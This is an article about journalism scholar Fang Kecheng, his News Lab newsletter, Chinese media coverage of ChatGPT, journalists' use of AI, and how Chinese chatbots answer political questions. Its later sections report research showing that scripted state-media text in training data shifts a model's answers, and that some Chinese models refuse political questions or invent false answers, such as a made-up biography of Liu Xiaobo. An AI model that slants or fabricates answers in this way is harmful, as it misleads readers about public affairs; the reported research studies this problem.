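# Fang Kecheng's News Lab newsletter and its coverage of generative AI

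## Fang Kecheng and the News Lab newsletter

News Lab (新闻实验室) is a Chinese-language newsletter and WeChat account about journalism and media. Its founder, Fang Kecheng (方可成), used to report on politics for the newspaper Southern Weekly and now teaches journalism at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, has affected much of what Fang studies, including how reporters and researchers work, how Chinese readers find information, and how far they can trust it.

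Fang has written in several places, including News Lab. An academic article under his name alone is good evidence of what he thinks, but weaker evidence about News Lab, which has a second writer and a different audience. Readers get News Lab by email or inside WeChat, a Chinese app where people and organisations run channels called "public accounts" that publish articles to followers.

### From Southern Weekly to Hong Kong

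Fang earned two journalism degrees at Peking University and then worked for three years as a political journalist at Southern Weekly (南方周末), according to his 2019 biography on ChinaFile. In early autumn 2011, while still at the paper, he started CNPolitics, a website that explains social science research to Chinese readers, as he recalled in Made in China Journal's *CNPolitics* (2019). In a conversation with a former colleague that appears in China Media Project's *Finding a niche with innovative stories* (2021), he gives the year he left the paper as 2013, with a question mark.

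He then moved to the United States for a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, where he was still a candidate in March 2019. By March 2021 he had a staff page, *FANG, Kecheng*, at CUHK in Hong Kong. He is an assistant professor there and directs the master's programme in journalism, and he received the Association for Chinese Communication Studies' Early Career Award in 2024, according to his author page at the Made in China Journal.

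Much of Fang's research concerns who supplies news in China and how large platforms affect it. These platforms, such as WeChat and the video site Bilibili, host content and control how it reaches readers. Two kinds of publisher compete on them. Institutional media are news organisations with an official publishing licence, while zimeiti (自媒体, "self-media") are people and teams who publish without one. Fang wrote a 2021 article about the commercial logic zimeiti work under. News Lab's own WeChat account also seems to count as zimeiti, since an academic founded it outside any newspaper or broadcaster.

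The publications listed on Fang's current CUHK page include work on how People's Daily and the state broadcaster CCTV turned tabloid on social media, how "rumour-debunking" was used as a tool of censorship during the COVID-19 outbreak, and why women who study journalism in China do or don't go into it. With David Bandurski, he also wrote the introduction to a book on the 2013 protests at Southern Weekly, his old paper. None of the listed titles mentions AI. The list runs to 2024 but omits *Who is ChatGPT* (Fang, 2023), his article on ChatGPT as a research tool. It does include *Quality Journalism in China Is Not Dead* (Fang, 2024), on where good Chinese reporting now appears. Fang came to generative AI from the study of news and platforms, and it is a small part of his published research.

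### The newsletter and its issue on deepfakes

News Lab existed by March 2019, when ChinaFile described it as a WeChat public account focusing on media literacy, roughly the skill of judging what one reads and watches. Reletter, a commercial directory of newsletters, lists the email edition as *新闻实验室Newsletter*. It names Fang and Ting Zhang as the writers and describes a twice-weekly publication with free and paid parts.

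It is unclear whether News Lab still comes out. The directory Reletter dates issues only as "a month ago" or "2 months ago", but one issue listed as two months old marks a month since Joe Biden left the US presidential race, so it dates from about 21 August 2024. The entry therefore describes the newsletter as it stood around October 2024. The newest issue listed was by then a month old, even though the newsletter appears twice a week. The directory may list only some issues, or the writers may have slowed down, but neither would show that they stopped.

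Two of the four issues in that entry have summaries, and one of those two issues concerns AI. It dates from about September 2024 and covers sexual deepfakes in South Korea. Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings into which software has inserted a real person's face or voice. According to the issue's one-sentence summary, at the end of August 2024 a South Korean X user called "(cat) S.K Feminist" exposed a large number of sex crimes involving pornography made with face-swapping software, and called them a second "Nth Room". The Nth Room was an earlier South Korean case in which men coerced women and girls into making sexual videos and sold the footage through chat rooms on Telegram, a messaging app.

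In *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes*, Gong (2024) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the targets included students of all ages, teachers, soldiers and journalists. Protesters in Seoul on 30 August wore eye masks and held posters calling the state an accomplice. By early September the authorities were investigating Telegram.

News Lab picked up a major story about generative AI within weeks, and the story was about abuse rather than new products. The X user made the comparison with the Nth Room, and the summary contains no judgement by Fang or Ting Zhang on the software, Telegram or the South Korean police. One issue cannot represent the newsletter's coverage of AI over several years.

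### ChatGPT reaches China

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text, its training data, to predict what comes next. A user types a question or instruction, called the prompt, and the model generates a reply. Sometimes the reply presents a falsehood as fact, which is usually called hallucination and is an obvious worry for anyone who teaches journalists.

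OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but people found ways around the restriction, according to Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*. The newsletter also cites, without confirming it, a Nikkei Asia report that regulators had told Tencent, Alibaba and other companies not to give users access. Many people on Chinese social media still discussed ChatGPT and asked why no Chinese company had made something like it first, according to What's on Weibo's *ChatGPT in China*.

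Chinese companies hurried to respond. By 26 February 2023, Baidu, Alibaba, JD, Huawei and NetEase had all confirmed that they were working on similar products, according to the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2023). Baidu planned to open its chatbot to the public in March, at first inside its search engine, and Alibaba was testing its own with employees. NetEase's education arm was trying out AI for speaking practice and marking essays. In *China's ChatGPT Fever*, Irene Zhang (2023) added that a co-founder of the takeaway app Meituan had come out of retirement to build a Chinese OpenAI. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023) reported that one Chinese chatbot, ChatYuan, had already launched and suspended its service by mid-February.

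### How the Chinese press covered it

A country where few people could officially use ChatGPT searched for it online more than any other. Chen, Chen and Lu (2025), in *Buzz Across Borders*, tried to work out how the news media helped bring that about. They gathered a year of material containing the word "ChatGPT", from the day of its release to 30 November 2023, in four sets:

- 30,061 posts by media accounts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, which stood for Chinese news
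- 226,374 Weibo posts by everyone else
- 71,457 articles from English-language news outlets around the world
- 807,508 Facebook posts, which stood for public discussion outside China

English-language outlets and Facebook users took up ChatGPT soon after its release, while Chinese media and Weibo users paid it little attention until late January 2023. Chinese attention then rose steeply and peaked in February. About four months after the peak, Chinese coverage had fallen to a low level and stayed there, while coverage elsewhere peaked several more times. Part of that drop may come from the search term. By the summer of 2023 there were Chinese products to write about, and a Weibo post about Baidu's chatbot that never mentioned ChatGPT would not have entered the data.

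To see what drove Chinese coverage, Chen and colleagues turned each set into a daily count and took the change from one day to the next. If $y_t$ stands for the four changes on day $t$, their model is

$$y_t = c + A_1 y_{t-1} + A_2 y_{t-2} + \dots + A_5 y_{t-5} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $c$ is a constant, the matrices $A_1$ to $A_5$ hold the weights of the previous five days, and $\varepsilon_t$ is what the model leaves unexplained. They then ran a Granger test, which asks whether the past of one series improves the forecast of another beyond what the rest of the model already predicts. Weibo chatter helped to forecast Chinese news very clearly (p < 0.001). Facebook did so less strongly (p = 0.013), and English-language news only just, with a p-value of 0.050 on one version of the test and 0.048 on the other.

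Chen and colleagues take this as support for the idea that influence flows from the core countries of the world's media, above all the US and Britain, to China, but the result for English-language news is weak support for that. More generally, "Granger-causes" means "helps to forecast". If a product launch excited Facebook users on Monday and journalists in a Beijing newsroom on Wednesday, the same pattern would appear without either group influencing the other. The finding about Weibo is the strongest of the three, and it fits editors' ordinary habit of watching what is trending.

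To find out what the coverage was about, the researchers chose keywords for six topics and had a program sort the articles based on which other words tended to appear with those keywords.

| Topic | Chinese news | English-language news |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tech companies | 18.5% | 14.9% |
| US tech companies | 17.4% | 14.6% |
| Ethical and legal concerns | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Finance | 11.1% | 13.8% |
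| Education | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Regulation | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| Other | 19.1% | 14.1% |

Every difference on the six named topics is statistically significant, but with 22,635 Chinese items and 58,360 English ones, almost any difference would be. The gap on regulation is 1.4 percentage points, and I wouldn't conclude much from it.

English-language outlets gave education 50% more space than Chinese outlets did. Chen and colleagues suggest that restricted access to ChatGPT may have left the Chinese public less familiar with its effects on education and less interested in them, so outlets covered topics more immediately relevant to their audience. Chinese outlets wrote more about companies, both Chinese and American.

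The frenzy lasted two weeks, from 27 January to 9 February 2023, and produced 2,259 news posts. The financial news service Cailian Press posted the most, with 80, followed by Sina Tech with 64, IT Home with 43 and Forbes China with 40. No Communist Party newspaper or central state outlet made the top ten. The outlets also copied one another freely. They shared hashtags that read like headlines, and one about Microsoft putting ChatGPT into its search engine Bing appeared 86 times. The eighth, ninth and tenth most reposted items had the same content and video but came from three different accounts.

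Chen and colleagues also see nationalism at work, but their evidence for it is weaker. It relies on their interpretation of the most reposted items about Baidu's chatbot, such as a Sina Tech post with 6,602 reposts that noted a rise of nearly 6% in Baidu's share price. People could have reposted it out of national pride, but they could equally have done so because they own shares.

### Investigations on WeChat

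All the Chinese material in that study comes from Weibo. On WeChat, where News Lab has its account, a slower and more critical kind of reporting on AI had been under way for years. Ji Xiaolu, a postgraduate student at the University of Amsterdam, and Joanne Kuai, a doctoral candidate at Karlstad University, studied 23 of the most influential investigative reports on AI published there between 2019 and 2023. Their account of the work first ran in the online magazine Sixth Tone and is also available as Redian's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*

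They found three complaints. The first was that machine logic had entered parts of life that people think of as human. A 2019 report in Vista View magazine described online daters who learned to click on the "right" profiles to get better recommendations, instead of following their feelings. The second was that apps turn people's behaviour into data for algorithms that even their engineers barely understand. The third was about work. People Magazine investigated food delivery riders who risked their lives to meet the delivery times an algorithm had set, or else paid a fine. The magazine described them as "trapped in the system", which became a common metaphor.

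American investigations have tended to focus on discrimination, such as the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software that predicted criminality and was biased against Black people. The Chinese reports focused more on daily life, and some did not begin with AI. The People reporter set out to learn why delivery riders had so many accidents and came across the algorithm while reporting.

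Some of this reporting had results. After the People article spread, two large companies promised to change their apps and improve riders' conditions, and media pressure helped curb facial recognition at hotel check-ins. Ji and Kuai add that outsiders can hardly check whether companies keep such promises, and that an investigation is more likely to change something when regulators already care about the issue.

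The 23 reports were selected for their influence, so they aren't evidence of how common such criticism was on WeChat. They describe software that ranks, matches, schedules and watches people, and most of the period they cover came before ChatGPT. Chinese journalists were thus already practised at writing critically about algorithms when chatbots arrived, starting with the people affected.

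## Generative AI in the work of researchers and journalists

Chinese reporters had spent years investigating how algorithms affected delivery riders and online daters. ChatGPT could do part of a reporter's own job, and part of a professor's. Fang's 2023 article on ChatGPT discusses professors' work in social science, so anything it implies for newsrooms is an inference.

### Twelve scholars question ChatGPT

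The article grew out of an experiment at *Communication and Society*, a Chinese-language journal in Hong Kong. In July 2023 the editorial board had 12 Chinese communication scholars ask ChatGPT where their field was going, how to work with other disciplines, and how AI might help or threaten their research. The journal printed the highlights as *A Dialogue Between Chinese Communication Scholars and ChatGPT* (Lee, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), with a recommended citation that names ChatGPT as first author. Fung (2023) writes in the editor's note to the issue, *The Social and Commercial Impacts of Social Media and Digital Platforms*, that the board wanted to test whether AI could hold a deep academic conversation. The board invited Fang and Xiao Xiaosui, a retired professor from Hong Kong Baptist University, to judge the answers.

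The journal repeated its interview with GPT-3.5 twice in late July, a sensible precaution because the program can answer the same question in different ways. After analysing all three runs, Xiao Xiaosui (2023) concluded in *"Human-Machine Friendship is as Tranquil as Water"* that the model could understand and answer only at a shallow level. He advised scholars not to rely on it completely and to keep a certain distance.

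Fang used ChatGPT's answers, along with recent research and industry discussion, to consider what role a language model could have in research. The answers are weak evidence for this, because some of the questions concerned AI's usefulness to scholars, and a model's description of its abilities doesn't test them. The contents page of *Communication and Society* (2023) lists his piece under "Dialogue", separately from the research articles, and it is best read as informed commentary.

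### Student, assistant, project leader

Fang proposes three roles for generative AI: the diligent student, the reliable research assistant, and the independent principal investigator, who leads a project and answers for it. Each role would presumably require of a model what the job normally requires of a person, though Fang may distinguish the roles differently.

In his Chinese title, the student is an undergraduate. A diligent undergraduate covers the standard reading, summarises it clearly and hands in passable work. Mistakes are tolerable in this role because a teacher who knows the subject reads everything the model produces. GPT-3.5 was probably good enough for the role, and Xiao's complaint about shallow answers is one that many teachers make about essays.

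An assistant's work has to be accurate even when nobody checks it. A professor who asks an assistant to check fifty references wants to avoid checking them herself. If a model invents one of the fifty and she can't tell which, she has to check them all and loses most of the time saved. So a model could write far better than GPT-3.5 and still fail as an assistant if its errors were rare but unpredictable.

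The principal investigator chooses a question worth asking, designs the study, judges what the evidence supports and takes the blame if the conclusions are wrong. Taking the blame, unlike the other tasks, isn't a skill. A university can dismiss a professor who makes up data but has no comparable sanction for a model, so a person would still be answerable for the project even if a model did all the intellectual work.

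Two years later, Hu Shiyun and Yi Junjian (2025), in *智能之光* ("The Light of Intelligence"), a Peking University working paper, drew up a similar list of four roles for economics and management research: adviser, research assistant, agent and friend. The adviser comments on the researcher's ideas, which reverses Fang's first role, where the researcher marks the model's work. The research assistant does tasks such as sorting literature, formatting references and helping with derivations. The agent stands in for human subjects, imitating people's decisions so that economists can experiment on it. The friend, which is hardly a research role, gives career advice and emotional support.

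Nothing on their list corresponds to the principal investigator. Hu and Yi regard theoretical work as the core ability of human scientists, but they base this view on reasoning about the nature of social science and language models, not on tests of whether a model can do such work. Models have also advanced a great deal since September 2025, and even more since GPT-3.5. Neither their paper nor Xiao's verdict can settle how close a model now comes to Fang's third role.

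### Data, prompts and understanding

Fang then turns to three issues that apply across the roles, starting with training data. Good Chinese text is in short supply, which matters to anyone who uses a model to study Chinese media. It matters more when the model is an assistant than when it is a student, because a user who is teaching the model can catch its blind spots, while an assistant's may go straight into the published result.

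The second is how to write prompts. The same model can do badly or well depending on the instructions, so some poor answers are the user's fault. This is a reason for caution about the July experiment, in which the scholars interviewed ChatGPT as they might interview a colleague. A bland reply to a broad question doesn't show how the model would handle a narrow task with clear instructions and examples.

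His last issue is whether a model built on probabilities could have any capacity for cognition. Such a model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probability of each word, or piece of a word, given everything before it:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Because nothing in this formula refers to the world outside the text, sceptics deny that the model understands anything. Others usually reply that predicting text about the world very well may require some internal picture of the world. The dispute makes little practical difference for the student and the assistant, since someone can check their work against the sources. It matters more for a principal investigator, whose judgement others have to trust.

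Fang concludes that social scientists should stay calm, keep control of their own scholarship and actively look for ways to use the models. His English abstract describes this last step as tapping "the intelligence of LLMs" (large language models), while his Chinese abstract describes it as scholars connecting their own intelligence with the models' capabilities. The difference may just be loose translation, but it makes either version risky to quote as Fang's answer to whether models think.

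The advice to "keep control" is sensible but too general to help a scholar decide which tasks to hand over. The roles are more useful for that because each implies a different amount of checking.

### How Chinese journalists use it

Fang wrote about research, but the roles he described apply fairly well to journalism, since reporters also gather material, check it and put their names to the result. Journalists also have deadlines and confidential sources, and in China they work under political control.

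In February 2023 the WeChat account 传媒茶话会 ("Media Tea Party") asked journalists who had tried ChatGPT what they thought of it, for *部分人被淘汰不可避免!但ChatGPT真能颠覆新闻业吗?* (2023), an article on whether ChatGPT could upend journalism. Wen Qiao, a reporter at a business newspaper, thought it could easily produce a news flash or a short item. Such pieces are routine student work, and an editor is the first to read them. One journalist felt less anxious after trying ChatGPT, and another worried for data editors.

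By the middle of the decade, journalists were using the models more like assistants, but privately. For *Can GenAI Move from Individual Use to Collaborative Work?* (2026), Qing Xiao, Hu and colleagues interviewed 27 newsroom managers, editors and front-line journalists in China. The journalists often used generative AI for daily tasks, and it was mainly up to each of them to ensure the results met professional standards. Teams had no common way of working with it, and people were reluctant to share how they used it. Meanwhile, their employers spent heavily on building systems. The state news agency Xinhua released its own language model in July 2023 and soon used generative AI to make videos about a student sports event in Chengdu.

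All 27 interviewees had taken part in early adoption, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is. They do suggest a problem that Fang's comparison of AI to an assistant obscures. Colleagues know who a human assistant is and learn which jobs to trust her with. If each reporter uses a model quietly, an editor may not know which parts of a draft came from it, and the newsroom never learns where it tends to fail.

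Embarrassment may explain some of the secrecy. In *Generative AI, Digital Autonomy, and the Future of Communication Research* (Cools and Ho, 2026), Hannes Cools discusses "AI shame" in journalism at large. *Adoption of AI Technology Among Chinese Journalists* (Zhang, Gao and Xiao, 2026), a national survey of 652 journalists, found that they were more likely to adopt AI if they thought it useful, had a favourable attitude to it, or felt that people who mattered to them expected them to use it. The link with usefulness could run the other way, because people who already use a tool have reason to call it useful. But if colleagues' expectations do matter, the secrecy that Xiao and colleagues found may be holding adoption back.

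Media organisations' own AI systems seem to matter less to reporters than general chatbots. Wang Chenyao and Song Qinyu (2025), in *"大模型焦虑"何解* ("Explaining 'large-model anxiety'"), counted 26 models that Chinese news media had registered with the internet regulator by October 2025. One, from a broadcaster in Jiangsu, was trained on 400,000 hours of media material. But when Wang and Song read journalists' accounts of making their showcase work, including prize-winning stories, they found mostly general tools. A state television reporter used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to prepare interview questions, and Liaoning Daily used AI to restore old photographs. In one team, a colleague tried more than a thousand times to get a suitable picture from a model, which supports Fang's emphasis on prompts.

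Wang and Song's material consists of what the media most wanted to show off, so its omissions are revealing. It contains few figures on results, and hardly any of the organisations mention how their model makes money.

Wang Feng, editor-in-chief of the Financial Times's Chinese edition, described stricter limits in an interview for China Media Project's *Newsroom Standards in the AI Era* (2025). His staff use AI mainly for peripheral tasks (transcripts, interview questions, headlines and audio summaries). An AI draft, he said, "absolutely cannot be published directly". Staff check what AI produces, and whoever uses it is fully responsible for accuracy. If a recording is sensitive, he advises them to transcribe it by hand instead of uploading it to a Chinese company's servers. He rarely uses DeepSeek for interviews or content because it makes things up too often.

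He used the same tools much more freely for his own textbook than for a news story. He uploaded between 600 and 700 pages of lecture slides, had an AI agent called Manus draft the structure, and used ChatGPT to check facts, fill gaps and connect the argument. The lectures were his, but this goes well beyond an assistant's job. Newsroom rules therefore reflect what editors will permit and are a poor measure of what the models can do.

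"Keeping control" also means something different in state media. A social scientist who follows Fang's advice relies on her own judgement, but a reporter at China Media Group, the state broadcasting conglomerate, must also follow the Party's. Under the group's interim rules on AI, issued in March 2024, "adhering to correct guidance is always the foremost principle".

For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 journalists, most of whom saw AI as a practical tool for efficiency while recognising its importance to society. They rejected the label "media hype" and called their coverage balanced and driven by events. That description is hard to reconcile with the fortnight in early 2023 when Chinese outlets copied one another's ChatGPT stories. The episode fits well with researchers' definition of media hype as a wave of news that feeds on itself.

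Wang and Song give a later example from the summer of 2025, when Chinese and American outlets reported that research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that using AI makes people stupider. The study began with 54 students and ended with 18, who wrote essays in 20-minute sessions over four months. Wang and Song saw hardly any outlets give readers these basic facts.

### Wang Chenyao's "adversarial cooperation"

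Wang Chenyao runs a laboratory on news innovation at Nanjing University. For its annual report, Wang and Zhang Yulong (2025) reviewed 323 papers, articles and reports from 2024. They found that it was becoming clearer how generative AI would enter newsrooms, and that worry about polluted information was growing. In early 2025, Wang showed eight groups of her first-year students five captioned pictures and asked them to pick the only true one. Two groups chose correctly, about as many as would by guessing (Wang and Feng Li, 2025).

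Wang and Feng distinguish innovation that uses AI to do existing newsroom work faster from innovation that rethinks what journalism is for in a world full of AI. They think the second matters more, and they want journalism to be an equal partner of AI companies instead of a follower.

With Song, Wang gives a reason. News and language models conflict in how they represent the world, and in their view nobody can or should reconcile the two. They make the case on three points:

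- **Facts.** A reporter finds something out and makes the report match it. A model produces text that is plausible given its data. When it is accurate, it agrees with facts that others have established.
- **Time.** Training data stops at some date, and even a model that searches the web can find only what someone has already put there.
- **The public.** News gives everyone the same important information, including things they didn't ask for. A model answers one user's request, and its maker wants that user satisfied.

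The argument about facts is the strongest, but it proves less than Wang and Song think. Most reporters didn't witness what they report either. They put it together from documents and testimony, as a model could. But unlike a model, a reporter can ring the witness back, visit the place and take responsibility for the story. In July 2025 several Chinese news organisations published a false AI-written report of a court case involving the actor Wang Yibo without checking it.

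Wang and Song overstate their point about time. Company filings and court records often appear online before any reporter has read them, so a model with access can use them before they become news. The third point is about products more than models. Wang Feng's newsroom uses AI to cut a 2,000-word article to 200 words and read the summary aloud, then sends the recording to its readers on WeChat every day.

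Wang and Song's answer is "adversarial cooperation", a term they take from psychology, where researchers with opposing theories design an experiment together instead of attacking each other in print, sometimes with a neutral referee. The method depends on both sides accepting that the result might prove them wrong. Wang and Song start from a conflict they consider permanent and propose no experiment, so their approach is closer to bargaining from a position of strength.

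They want the state to require approved news outlets to label their work as news, and platforms to give that work more reach. News organisations would negotiate collectively with AI companies, above all over data, because a single newspaper has little leverage. Newsrooms would spend most of the money on people instead of tools. Wang and Song suspect that tedious work has value, since reporters often find their story while rereading their notes, and beginners learn the trade that way. The same worry applies to Fang's research assistant. If models take over the assistants' work, universities will need another way to train principal investigators.

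Wang and Song don't cite Fang, and their article addresses a different profession, but like Fang they reject avoiding the models and insist that people stay in charge. Both articles use the Chinese phrase *zhuti diwei* (主体地位), roughly the standing of the one who acts and decides. Fang wants scholars to keep that standing, while Wang and Song deny that any tool could share it.

Fang asks whether a model can understand. Wang and Song answer the question for journalism, arguing that even a future superintelligence with its own senses could not report its experience in a way people would understand. They call "human-machine collaboration" a misleading phrase because it treats the machine too much like a person. They would presumably dislike Fang's comparison to a student, an assistant and a principal investigator for the same reason, although it helps people decide how closely to check the work.

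A single scholar can also follow Fang's advice right away. Wang and Song's advice depends on regulators, platforms and an industry acting together, and their news label would go to outlets on an official list. An academic's WeChat newsletter would probably not qualify for the label, however careful its reporting.

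## How Chinese readers find information and how reliable it is

An official licence doesn't reliably indicate where good Chinese journalism appears. In his 2024 essay, Fang argues that serious reporting has survived twelve years of tightening controls under Xi Jinping but has scattered, so readers have to look for it in several places. Chatbots and AI search draw on much of the same writing, though the essay doesn't discuss AI.

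### Where good reporting survives

Chinese readers still get some of their information from licensed, state-owned outlets such as Caixin, The Paper and The Beijing News. The licence gives journalists press credentials and some protection against reprisals, and in return they accept limits on what they publish. Fang calls this arrangement a "bulletproof cage". The limits have tightened over time. Southern Metropolis Daily ran 169 investigative stories in 2011 and six in 2019.

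The report that most impressed Fang in 2024 came from Positive Connections, a team founded by veterans of Southern Weekly and GQ China. The team spent five months investigating the sexual exploitation of an 11-year-old girl and published a 19,000-character report. It has no licence, so it avoids hard news and openly political subjects.

Other writers, some of them anonymous, take bigger risks. After a car attack killed 35 people in Zhuhai in November 2024, institutional media published little, and independent journalists described the scene on WeChat accounts. Others publish outside the Chinese internet, on Instagram or in Substack newsletters.

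Zimeiti can also be quicker than news organisations. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and tech zimeiti were actively covering it by the 26th. Most Chinese news organisations began covering it heavily only after the 27th, according to Wang and Feng, who blame the delay on newsrooms not treating AI as a beat. That put the newsrooms perhaps a day or two behind the zimeiti.

### The cooking-oil investigation

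In July 2024 The Beijing News reported that tankers were carrying cooking oil after carrying an industrial oil made from coal. The reporter, Han Futao, traced one tanker that delivered its chemical load and took on cooking oil three days later without being cleaned in between. Wang and Feng say the investigation required following tankers on motorways for months.

A Bilibili user then used publicly available data to trace the same tanker's earlier trips and found that it had also carried animal feed. The video passed a million views in 12 hours. It later disappeared from Bilibili, but people reposted it widely on other platforms. Rumours that Han had disappeared proved false, and he kept his job.

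The case ended with a government report that Fang calls perfunctory. He contrasts this with 2008, when a newspaper's exposure of contaminated milk powder led to public action and policy changes, and concludes that dispersed journalism has less power to bring about change. The comparison is suggestive, but the milk had made huge numbers of babies ill and the oil story had no comparable count of victims, so officials would have been under more pressure in 2008 however the press was organised.

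### Three problems with platforms

Fang doesn't put all of this down to censorship. Chinese news organisations depend on platforms to reach readers, and he finds three faults with that:

- **Articles vanish.** Posts in a feed are easily lost or deleted, which makes it very hard to keep a record of what journalists found.
- **Income depends on advertising.** Platforms restrict subscriptions, and few outlets have a website or app of their own through which to sell them.
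- **Readers stay inside the platforms.** When someone reposts a censored article on a website or in a newsletter, few people in China go there to read it.

Fang fears this is splitting the public in two. Some people seek out good information and use VPNs to get round China's internet blocks and reach independent sources. Most rely on what platforms' algorithms and censors leave in their feeds. He gives no figures for either group, and many people may belong to both, reading foreign newsletters but also scrolling through short videos.

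News Lab's email edition avoids some of these problems, though Fang doesn't make the connection in his essay. Old issues stay in subscribers' inboxes whatever happens on WeChat, and some readers pay. But Fang still has to persuade people to read something outside the apps they already use.

There is no evidence of what News Lab has told its readers about chatbots, AI search or machine-written text. Reletter summarises only two issues, the one on South Korean deepfakes and one on Kamala Harris's rise from unpopular vice-president to serious contender, and neither summary mentions AI as a source of information.

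### From missing text to a chatbot's answer

Fang's three problems concern human readers, and extending them to chatbots is an inference. Fang did name training data as a key issue in his 2023 article on ChatGPT. Missing or poor text can affect an answer in Chinese through training, which works roughly like this:

1. A developer gathers text, much of it with crawlers, programs that copy pages from the open web. Crawlers miss pages that a platform has already deleted, and much of what sits inside apps or behind paywalls.
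2. The developer filters the text and trains a model to predict it. The model learns phrases that recur on thousands of pages better than a fact that appears on one.
3. Further training teaches the model how to answer users, including which questions to decline.
4. When a user asks about an event, the model produces a likely answer. If it has seen little about the event, it may repeat the commonest version or make something up.

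Deletion also changes the balance of what remains. Suppose a crawler could find 100 articles about a scandal, 20 of which repeat an official script. If platforms delete 60 of the other 80, the scripted share rises from 20% to 50% without officials writing anything new.

In a live search, the chatbot turns the question into a search query, fetches some pages and writes an answer from them. A model trained before a page vanished may retain something of it, but search can't fetch a page that no longer exists. Someone asking about the tankers might get a summary of the government's report, with accurate citations and no mention of animal feed.

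The best evidence for the training route comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought, then looked for long matching passages in CulturaX, a public dataset for training models. More than 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, which is 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the scripted text.

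To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, an American model. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect. Llama 2 had originally been trained on little Chinese text, which may have made it unusually easy to influence.

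Waight and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Research assistants read each pair of answers in one language, without knowing which was which, and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about half. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the comparison on 2026 models and found the same pattern in all of them. A favourable answer isn't necessarily false, and Fortune (2026) points out that the research doesn't show Beijing deliberately manipulating American models.

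The problem may be worse in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, estimates that state media make up 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

### The shortage of good Chinese text

In early 2023, the usual worry was that low-quality text would make Chinese chatbots perform badly. Language Log's *Vignettes of quality data impoverishment in the world of PRC AI* quotes two reports from that February. In one, from the Financial Times, analysts called the lack of high-quality Chinese text online a barrier to training and said that Baidu's earlier chatbot, Plato, couldn't even answer when Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma was born.

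In the other report, Xiao Fang of the business outlet Jiemian blamed the platforms. Xiao wrote that they had turned themselves into "data silos" to keep users and traffic, and that they judged content by whether it killed time and made money. English accounted for 60.4% of the world's top ten million websites in 2021 and Chinese for 1.4%, although the two languages had similar numbers of users. That count excludes what people write inside WeChat, which most crawlers also miss. Fang Kecheng would later describe the same closed platforms from a journalist's perspective rather than a developer's.

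Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter that had translated Xiao's article, doubted that the quality of discussion in a language would decide how good its models became. He was right, as Chinese models had largely caught up in ordinary Chinese conversation by June 2026, according to Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026). They were especially strong among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Over the previous year, they made up about 41% of worldwide downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models.

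Chinese models still trail the best American ones. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026) reported that new tests by the company Artificial Analysis found Chinese open-weight models behind their American rivals. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months and blames export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying from American models. Huxiu's list of causes includes American companies' richer data from real users at work. Neither Ahmed nor Huxiu blames a shortage of good Chinese text. A model can apparently learn a great deal from English and use it in Chinese.

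That helps with chemistry or programming, but much less with a local scandal that only Chinese reporters covered. It also doesn't stop a model from refusing to answer. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found that censorship had narrowed what leading Chinese models would say without ruining their ability to answer open-ended questions. A chatbot can therefore work very well in Chinese and still be a bad source on Chinese public affairs.

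### Questions about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, most of them in both Chinese and English. They repeated each question in 100 separate conversations. Many of the questions concerned people and events that the government is known to censor.

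When asked questions in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. DeepSeek also gave the most completely wrong answers, about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Baichuan's figure was only about 8%, but it had fewer chances to be wrong because it refused most questions.

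In their wrong answers, the models sometimes disputed the question and sometimes left out the main point. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model answered that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and omitted the blocking system. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. An invented biography like this gives readers no sign that they should look elsewhere, as a refusal would.

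Chinese models refused somewhat less in English than in Chinese, which suggests that missing Chinese text wasn't the main cause, because the gap between Chinese and American models was far larger. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so poor technology probably wasn't the main reason either. Pan and Xu think companies are probably complying with 2023 rules that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", though they stress that their comparison can't prove this. ChatGLM, which refused least, was a version from before the rules took effect. If Pan and Xu are right, a Chinese chatbot might still decline to discuss a deleted article even if every copy came back online.

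The test used models from 2023 and early 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. Messing's newer comparison of nine current models measured tone instead of refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

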